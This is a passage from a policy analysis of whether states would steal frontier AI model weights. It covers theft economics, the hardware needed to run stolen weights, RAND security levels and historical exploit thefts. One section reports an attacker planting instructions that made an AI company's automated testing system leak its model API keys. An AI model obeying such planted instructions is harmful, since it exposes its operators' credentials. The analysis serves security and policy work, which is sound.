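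A thief also has to guess how long the advantage will last. Meserole told Congress that Mythos's impressive abilities fitted a long-standing trend. On one programming test, researchers had predicted a top score of 87 percent for early 2026; the leading models at the start of the year scored about 80, and Mythos later scored 93. If progress stays that regular and free models stay about as far behind, a state can estimate a copy's useful life before deciding to steal one.

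### Losing access after learning to use it

An agency that loses its accounts loses the alternative immediately, but it still knows what the model can do.

Suppose an agency has never had accounts and values AI help at half of what it would after a year's use. Its alternative to a stolen copy is the open-weight model, so the copy's advantage is half of 21, or 10.5, and N is −3.25. If the agency then gets accounts and learns their full value, N is −5.5, provided it doesn't care about secrecy. If it later loses the accounts for good, it has only the open-weight model to fall back on, so the copy's advantage rises to 21 and N rises to +2. This agency would therefore try to steal the weights only after gaining access and then losing it.

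Anthropic seems to expect an effect of this kind. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of a company document, lists the reasons Anthropic gives for thinking that weights will become harder to protect. One is that stricter customer checks, limits on deleting data immediately and defences against distillation, all of which Anthropic is strengthening, make other routes to the model's abilities harder to use and theft comparatively more attractive.

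The example probably exaggerates the danger for released models, because it assumes the agency can't regain access. The biology platform that Anthropic shut down regained access within days. An agency could also have learned the value of AI from DeepSeek, in which case Anthropic's decisions about accounts would have had little to do with it.

The agency has no account to lose on a restricted model, and if it already knows what such models can do, it is in the same position as after a permanent ban. It might still use someone else's access. ai.rud.is reports that in April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key, which gave them access to Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. (This may be the episode Bloomberg reported.) Anthropic closed the route the day it found out, and nobody reached the weights. Two weeks would be enough to search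 one product for flaws, but would not replace six months with a stolen copy.

### Larger buyers

The scale of use matters as much as secrecy. If an AI company used the model ten times as heavily as the agency, with ten times the benefit and running costs, and the theft cost no more, its expected gain would be 0.5 × (60 − 30) − 7, or +8, even if it put no value on secrecy. A company that used the copy to speed up its own research might also keep some of the benefit after free models caught up.

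Some abilities might be worth this much to a spy agency. Faisal reports that on 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a significant threat to cryptographic systems. Spies are already collecting encrypted messages, hoping to read them later, so a model that could make such discoveries would be valuable for years. They might prefer to steal the discoveries themselves, though, since a written description of a method is much smaller than a set of weights and needs no special hardware.

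### The hardware for one copy

Developers of closed models rarely publish how large their models are, so this example assumes one trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes. A common type of AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the thief needs at least 13 chips just to hold the model. The model of 2.8 trillion parameters mentioned earlier would need 35. Storing each parameter in half a byte would reduce the 13 chips to seven, perhaps with some loss of quality.

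Using the model takes more memory. To write each new token, a language model uses stored results for all the earlier tokens in the conversation. Each agent needs its own store, called a key-value cache, which grows as the agent reads and writes. The cache's size depends on the model's design, but if it is a tenth of a megabyte per token, an agent working with 100,000 tokens of code and notes would need 10 gigabytes.

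AI chips usually come in servers of eight. Two servers have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so after loading the weights the thief has 280 left, enough for at most 28 such agents. GTG-10007, the group in Changsha, used thirteen scheduled agents to collect public intelligence. A unit that wanted to run only those could probably manage with two servers, whose chips would cost $480,000 at an assumed $30,000 each.

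A thousand agents would need 10,000 gigabytes of memory for their caches, in addition to the memory for the weights. That would take at least 138 chips, assuming one huge system could share a single set of weights. If the thief instead bought more pairs of servers and ran 28 agents on each pair, it would need 36 pairs, or 576 chips, at a cost of about $17 million. Agents on the same chips also share computing power, so each one runs more slowly as others are added.

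A public service has to handle far more than this, so a state could have enough chips for its hackers but far too few for its AI industry.

### Chips in four countries

American export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but some of these countries would have more trouble than others getting the hardware to run a stolen model.

China has its own chip makers and many large data centres. Even 576 chips would not be many for a ministry there, so the controls would hardly stop a Chinese hacking unit from running a copy. They are a bigger obstacle to a Chinese company that wants to serve a stolen model to millions of customers while training its next one. Limits on renting American chips in foreign data centres would also affect mainly such companies. A spy agency has good reason not to put stolen weights in a foreign data centre, since the owner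 might discover them.

Russia has no comparable chip industry and has to get advanced chips through middlemen. It could probably find two servers for an elite unit. Several hundred chips would be harder to buy quietly and would take capacity from other military and civilian work, so a Russian agency would have to limit which operations could use the copy.

Iran and North Korea face even broader trade restrictions and have less computing of their own. Either might smuggle in a few servers, or store the weights abroad under a false name and risk their discovery. Some China-linked hackers already run open-weight models on their victims' cloud systems, but a 1,000-gigabyte model occupying 13 expensive chips would be hard to hide there. Hosted accounts and small downloaded models also suit these two states because they need little hardware.

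The controls therefore discourage theft most among the states that are probably least able to carry it out. A ban on accounts cuts Iran off from both the model and the chips that run it, while a Chinese agency can switch to its own machines.

### Thirty-eight routes and five levels

RAND's 2024 study introduced the security levels that AI companies and their critics now refer to. RAND identified 38 routes to a model's weights and sorted them into nine groups. The routes include exploiting a known software flaw, using a stolen password, bribing an employee, tampering with a supplier's product, and seizing the building by force. RAND asked security experts how feasible each route was for different kinds of attacker, and concluded that eight were probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for capable states.

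A company that defends well against one kind of attack can still lose its weights to another. Good software security, for example, does little to stop an employee whom a foreign agency has threatened.

| RAND level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login, records of who used the weights |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept on servers only, hardware security keys, outside reviews |
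| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware; four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

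RAND thought level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed sharply about the top ones. Some thought level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's best operation. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable.

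The same study explains why the cost of an attempt, C, may be low for a state. Buying or developing a way to break into a popular web browser might cost $500,000, but an agency that already has one can use it against many targets. The extra cost of attacking an AI company is then mostly staff time and the risk of exposing the method. North Korea reportedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year on hacking, so it could easily afford the $4 million in the worked example. A less experienced agency would have to build its tools first, so its C would be much higher.

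### What the developers promise

Anthropic has promised less about the highest security levels since February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages severe risks. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the British research centre GovAI, the company had previously committed to pausing if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind. GovAI gives a RAND security level as an example.

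The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the recommendations name RAND's level 4 and call for protection against insiders, including a company's chief executive. Thezvi objects that Anthropic should try to do at least what it thinks everyone should have to do. If the recommendations describe what safety requires, a company that does less is presumably not safe enough.

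Part of Anthropic's defence is that it cannot reach the higher levels alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary of the company's announcement, cites RAND's view that robust protection against state attackers is "currently not possible". But RAND wrote this about level 5. It said level 4 would greatly reduce a company's productivity, though it did not call it impossible.

Anthropic has strengthened its security all the same. Its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by April the company had concluded that Mythos was capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. It also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic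 by default. The post gives Anthropic's judgement about who might want the model and does not describe an attempt to steal it.

The August risk report lists ten controls on the weights, including approval by two people before anyone gets access. Anthropic redacted its caveats about six of them, so outsiders can't tell how complete those controls are.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* promises many of the same protections for models the company has not yet released. They include encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed access records, approval by more than one person, staff screening and tests by outside specialists. However, the framework doesn't specify a RAND level, so it's unclear which attackers OpenAI expects these measures to stop.

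Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework refers to RAND's levels. It recommends roughly level 2 for a model that would greatly help hackers, and level 3 or 4 for one that could speed up or automate AI research. The company evidently considers the theft of a research model more dangerous, which fits the larger benefit an AI laboratory could get from a copy.

### Whether this would stop a leading state

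Anthropic does not think its protections would stop a leading state. ai.rud.is reports that the company designed its current security standard to stop criminal groups, activists and corporate spies. The standard does not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers who combine several unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer meets the higher standard needed to stop them.

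Outside critics are harsher. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the White House National Security Council and has studied Anthropic and OpenAI, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below the level they need to defend against China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies' security spending did not match what they say about the risks, and that they should be required to do more.

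The ratings came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report. Faisal puts the companies at or just below level 3, whereas Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below it. Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating, but Anthropic concedes that it can't reliably stop the most capable attackers, so the dispute is mainly about how far short its security falls.

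Imperfect security can still change a thief's decision. In the worked example, reducing the chance of success from 50 to 35 percent would make attempting theft not worthwhile for the agency, whatever value it placed on secrecy. The AI company would still gain from trying if it had no hosted access, because it uses the model ten times as heavily. Such security measures would therefore discourage a hacking unit that wants better tools well before they discouraged a national AI project.

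A developer that restricts access to a model may still have just as many copies to guard. Mythos 5 and the public Fable 5 are the same model, so anyone who stole Fable 5's weights from a server serving ordinary customers would also have Mythos 5.

Limits on outgoing data can also reduce the value of a successful theft by slowing it down. Copying 1,000 gigabytes takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, a fast but ordinary connection. If the thief can send only 10 gigabytes a day without setting off an alarm, it takes 100 days, more than half of the copy's six-month lead. Even a three-month delay lowers the best result in the worked example from +2 to −4.75. RAND's experts disagreed about these limits, and some thought them ineffective and very disruptive to legitimate work. The limits also don't stop an employee from carrying a storage device out of the building.

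## Whether states have stolen hacking tools and AI secrets before

A spy agency that already had a good account with a commercial AI model, or a free model, might still steal a model's weights if it got the chance, even if the gain was too small to justify the theft. The closest precedents are thefts of exploits, which governments also prize, and thefts of trade secrets from AI companies.

### American exploits in Chinese hands

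Security companies use the name Equation Group for a very skilled team of hackers that they believe belongs to the US National Security Agency (NSA). Between August 2016 and April 2017, someone calling themselves the Shadow Brokers published many of the team's tools online. Two Chinese groups were already using some of them.

A hacking group that the security company Symantec calls Buckeye had a version of DoublePulsar, a program that gives hackers hidden access to a computer they have broken into. Symantec's *Buckeye* traces the group's use of the program back to an attack in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers released it. Symantec does not name countries, but Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) links the group to China.

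Buckeye may have obtained DoublePulsar without breaking into anything. Symantec favors the explanation that the group captured network traffic, perhaps during an Equation Group attack, and built its own version from what it found. Buckeye seems to have had only a few of the American tools, since it never used the program that manages them.

The group could also find flaws itself. It had used previously unknown flaws in Internet Explorer in 2010 and 2014, and the exploit it built to install DoublePulsar combined a flaw that the Equation Group also used with one that Buckeye apparently found on its own. That exploit could take complete control of a Windows computer over a network, while all the group's earlier known exploits were for Internet Explorer and Flash. Its alternative was to keep using those earlier exploits, which were useful but probably couldn't do the same job.

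Symantec published its findings in May 2019, more than three years after the Hong Kong attack. Eric Chien, a security director at the company, told CBS News he was surprised that the hackers had used the tools for two years without anyone noticing. By then American prosecutors had charged three alleged members of Buckeye, and someone had kept using the tools after the group seemed to disappear.

The other group was APT31, which years later used Gemini to analyse ways into American targets. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), a study from the security company Check Point, showed that APT31 had copied an Equation Group exploit called EpMe. EpMe gives a hacker who already has a foothold on a Windows computer full control of it. APT31's copy, which the researchers named Jian, contains the same arbitrary settings as the original, including a pair of characters that mean nothing in Chinese,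 Japanese or Korean.

Jian also contains code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. The Equation Group had also used that code in another exploit that did work on Windows 2000, and APT31 evidently left it in without knowing why it was there. A message in Jian also describes the wrong kind of flaw. APT31's programmers could therefore use and adapt an exploit they didn't fully understand and might not have been able to write themselves.

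APT31's alternative was probably an exploit of its own that worked on fewer computers. Itkin and Cohen examined an exploit built in 2018 that the NSA attributes to Chinese state hackers and that is packaged almost the same way as Jian. It worked on only one version of Windows. This is weak evidence about what APT31 could have built four years earlier, but it suggests that Chinese groups did develop exploits of this type.

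APT31 had made its copy, Jian, by October 2014. The defence company Lockheed Martin caught Jian in use, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017. But outsiders thought the exploit was APT31's own work until February 2021, so the theft stayed secret for more than six years.

Itkin and Cohen are confident that APT31 had the actual files. The group may have captured them when the Equation Group attacked a Chinese network, or a network elsewhere that APT31 was also watching, or it may have broken into the Equation Group's own systems. Only the last possibility resembles breaking into an AI company to steal its weights. Hackers have to send an exploit to a target's computer to use it, so others can capture it, whereas a hosted model's weights stay with the provider and users receive only its answers. Buckeye's method, if Symantec is right about it, was closer to distillation than to stealing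 weights.

### Exploits sold from inside a contractor

A more recent case involved an insider, Peter Williams. He was the general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the American defence company L3Harris that develops exploits for the US government and selected allies. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight exploits or parts of exploits and selling them to a Russian broker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, he misused his access to the company's secure network from about 2022 to 2025.

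Prosecutors did not name the broker, but details they read in court pointed to Operation Zero, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits*. Prosecutors put Williams's earnings at $1.3 million and his employer's losses at $35 million. The contracts also included regular payments to him for supporting the exploits after the sale.

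Operation Zero had other suppliers. It claims to buy exploits from their developers and resell them to customers outside NATO, including the Russian government (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*). It could have kept doing that instead of buying from Williams. Perhaps Trenchant's exploits were better than what independent developers offered, or perhaps Williams offered them at a good price.

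It is less clear whether the Russian government got these exploits. MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* reports that, according to the US Treasury, Operation Zero sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. A broker gives a state some distance from a theft, since an agency can buy stolen tools without having asked anyone to steal them.

Williams's case also weakens the argument that a thief would get only one chance because the victim would then tighten its security, since he kept taking new material for three years. A state with a similar source inside an AI company might receive each new model instead of relying on one that was going out of date.

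Another set of exploits may have come from the same contractor. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 iPhone exploits. In February 2025 Google found a surveillance company's customer using parts of it. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group, UNC6353, used it against Ukrainians, and by the end of the year Chinese criminals were using it to steal cryptocurrency. According to Schneier's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026), two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of the kit. Google could not tell how the kit had spread, so nothing firmly connects it to Williams.

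Coruna's history also suggests how exploits lose value. In January 2024, about 18 months before UNC6353 attacked the Ukrainians, Apple fixed the flaw that the kit used to get into recent iPhones. The kit still worked on phones whose owners had not updated them. Google Threat Intelligence Group later saw UNC6353 using DarkSword, a set of exploits for newer versions of the iPhone's software. Anthropic lists DarkSword among the tools of GTG-20006, the Russian group that ran much of its hacking through Claude. That group was content to rent its AI model while using exploits that other hackers also had.

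### Spying on technology companies

Evidence about AI companies is harder to interpret, because hackers can have many reasons to break into a technology firm. CrowdStrike (2026) found that China-linked hackers were behind more than 58 percent of targeted state intrusions against the sector between April 2025 and March 2026. It also named five Chinese groups that attacked technology companies more than any other industry.

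In its press release, CrowdStrike, which sells security, presents the theft of AI capabilities as the hackers' aim. Its summary of the research makes the weaker claim that AI is "likely a high-value target", which CrowdStrike infers from China's wish for technological self-sufficiency. Neither document names a stolen AI model.

Some of the attacks clearly had other purposes. Sunrise Panda went after email systems in East and Southeast Asia that might carry government messages. Murky Panda tried common passwords on accounts at more than 340 organisations, mostly American and many outside the technology industry. CrowdStrike also thinks Chinese hackers break into technology suppliers to reach the suppliers' customers. A group that breaks into a cloud company to read a ministry's email would count towards the 58 percent even if it had no interest in AI.

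North Korean operatives instead use false identities to get jobs at technology companies. One such group, Famous Chollima, accounted for 47 percent of the state-sponsored intrusions in the sector that were carried out manually. CrowdStrike thinks the group mainly wants money for the regime. But an operative hired by an AI company would already be past some of its defences and could receive new orders.

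Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* said in February 2026 that the company had not seen state groups directly attack frontier models or generative AI products. This is compatible with CrowdStrike's findings, since hackers can break into a technology company without attacking its models. However, the statement covered the preceding few months, and Anthropic did not announce Mythos until April, so it doesn't show how states responded to the model they had most reason to steal.

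### The engineer who copied Google's files

The best-known theft of AI secrets was less of a state operation than prosecutors claimed. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google, took thousands of pages of confidential information. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August but left the trade-secret convictions in place.

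Judge Chhabria found no sign at the trial that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government or that Ding meant to give its officials any secrets. The evidence merely suggested an intent "to make money off the Chinese government", the judge wrote, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Ding had founded a company in China to train large models and had applied to a government-sponsored talent programme.

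Ding's files described how to build and run the computers that train models, and the accounts of the case do not mention weights. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that the files covered Google's AI chips, how those chips communicate, and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. These files suited someone who wanted to train his own models. His company could have used a finished model sooner, but would not have learned from it how to make the next one.

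Prosecutors said former Google engineer Ding uploaded more than 500 files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. They charged him in March 2024, nearly two years after the uploads began. He was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that in October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to him.

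Williams and Ding both stole for their own profit. The Russian government was a customer of Williams's buyer, and Ding hoped to sell to the Chinese government. A government can therefore encourage thefts by being known to pay for the results, and investigators who look for an order from an intelligence agency may not find one.

### An attacker who wanted an unreleased Claude

The clearest known attempt to obtain a particular closed model came from a criminal. GTG-50020, the Russian speaker who attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days, had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial technology companies. This person took 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it.

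The attacker then targeted AI companies. According to Anthropic, the attacker planted instructions that caused one AI company's automated testing system to reveal its keys to several providers' models, and then tried the same method on the other companies. None of this led to the unreleased Claude model that the attacker wanted.

If one of the approaches had worked, the attacker could have sent prompts to the new model, probably under a customer's name. That access would have been useful to a criminal with no data centre, who would have had no hardware to run several terabytes of stolen weights.

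The choice of targets also fits someone looking for access. Many companies that test AI models or build products on them hold keys. The weights of an unreleased model are in far fewer places, so a thief who wanted them would have little reason to attack thirty companies. Anthropic has seen other groups look for ways into restricted models through vendors, outside testers and programmes for trusted users. These attempts also aim at access. They are evidence that people badly want the newest models, and they give AI companies good reason to protect keys, but they don't test the defences around the weights.

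A state could begin with the same kind of attack, since a few days of access to an unreleased model would help it decide whether the weights were worth stealing.

### The public record on stolen weights

A limited search of public sources up to early December 2026 found no confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. It could have missed one, such as a break-in at an AI company that received little coverage.

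Official accusations have concerned distillation. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China rejected the charge, according to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee had just unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, according to CNAS. The bill targets foreigners who extract the key features of closed models, so a headline about "model theft" may not refer to stolen weights.

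The precedents also suggest it is too early to expect news of recent thefts. The public learned about the Trenchant exploits and Buckeye's tools after about three years, and about Jian's origin after more than six. If a state stole a model in early 2025 and the theft took as long to emerge as Buckeye's, the public would learn of it in 2028. These cases include only thefts that somebody eventually discovered, so the typical delay may be longer.

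The silence is therefore slight evidence against a theft in 2023, when the models were much weaker. It is almost no evidence about 2026, when states have a much better reason to steal models such as Mythos.

### Where the comparison with exploits breaks down

Exploits and weights are both secret files that a thief can copy without the owner losing the original. They differ in how easy they are to steal and how long they stay useful.

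| | Stolen exploit | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Small enough to email | Up to several terabytes |
| What the thief needs to use it | An ordinary computer and a vulnerable target | Servers full of AI chips |
| What outsiders can capture during normal use | Often the exploit itself | Only the model's answers |
| What reduces its value | A fix from the software's maker | Better models that the thief can get elsewhere |
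| What the owner can do after a theft | Have the flaw fixed | Release a better model, but not disable the copy |

Model weights are harder to steal and use than hacking tools because they are larger and need more hardware. A group with little money can use a stolen exploit, as Coruna's spread to criminals shows, but it would struggle to run a large model. Hardware is much less of a problem for the Chinese and Russian states, at least for a small unit, so the comparison with stolen hacking tools fits them better than it fits most other thieves.

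Stolen weights also keep their value better than exploits. Once Microsoft fixes a flaw, an exploit for it stops working on every updated computer. A stolen model can do the same work a year later, and it loses only its advantage over the alternatives. Using an exploit also risks a victim finding it and reporting the flaw, as Lockheed Martin did with Jian, but a thief can run a stolen model every day on private servers without exposing the weights to anyone.

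The precedents are most misleading about what alternatives states have to stealing. Buckeye and APT31 could not become customers of the Equation Group, and Trenchant sold only to the American government and its allies. These thieves could develop exploits or buy different ones, but they could not pay for access to the ones they took. Their behaviour is therefore a poor guide to whether states would steal a released Claude or GPT, which they can use through an account, and a better guide to whether they would steal Mythos, which they can't use that way.

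They also seem to have got the exploits with little effort. Buckeye probably rebuilt its tool from captured traffic, APT31 may have found EpMe on a network it was already watching, and Williams was willing to sell. These cases suggest that being able to make its own exploits doesn't stop a group from taking someone else's when the opportunity comes, but none of them shows a state mounting a long and expensive operation to steal something when it had a good substitute.

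For weights, such an opportunity would most likely come from an insider. The earlier invented example assumed that an attempted theft would cost $4 million and have an even chance of success. If an employee instead delivered a working copy for the $1.3 million that Williams earned, and the other figures stayed the same, the purchase would be worthwhile if the agency valued keeping its prompts secret at about $260,000 a month, compared with about $2.7 million before. It is too generous to assume that delivery is certain, because few employees can copy the weights and the files are much harder to move than Trenchant's exploits. But a state that would never pay for a major operation against Anthropic might still accept an offer from someone who worked there.
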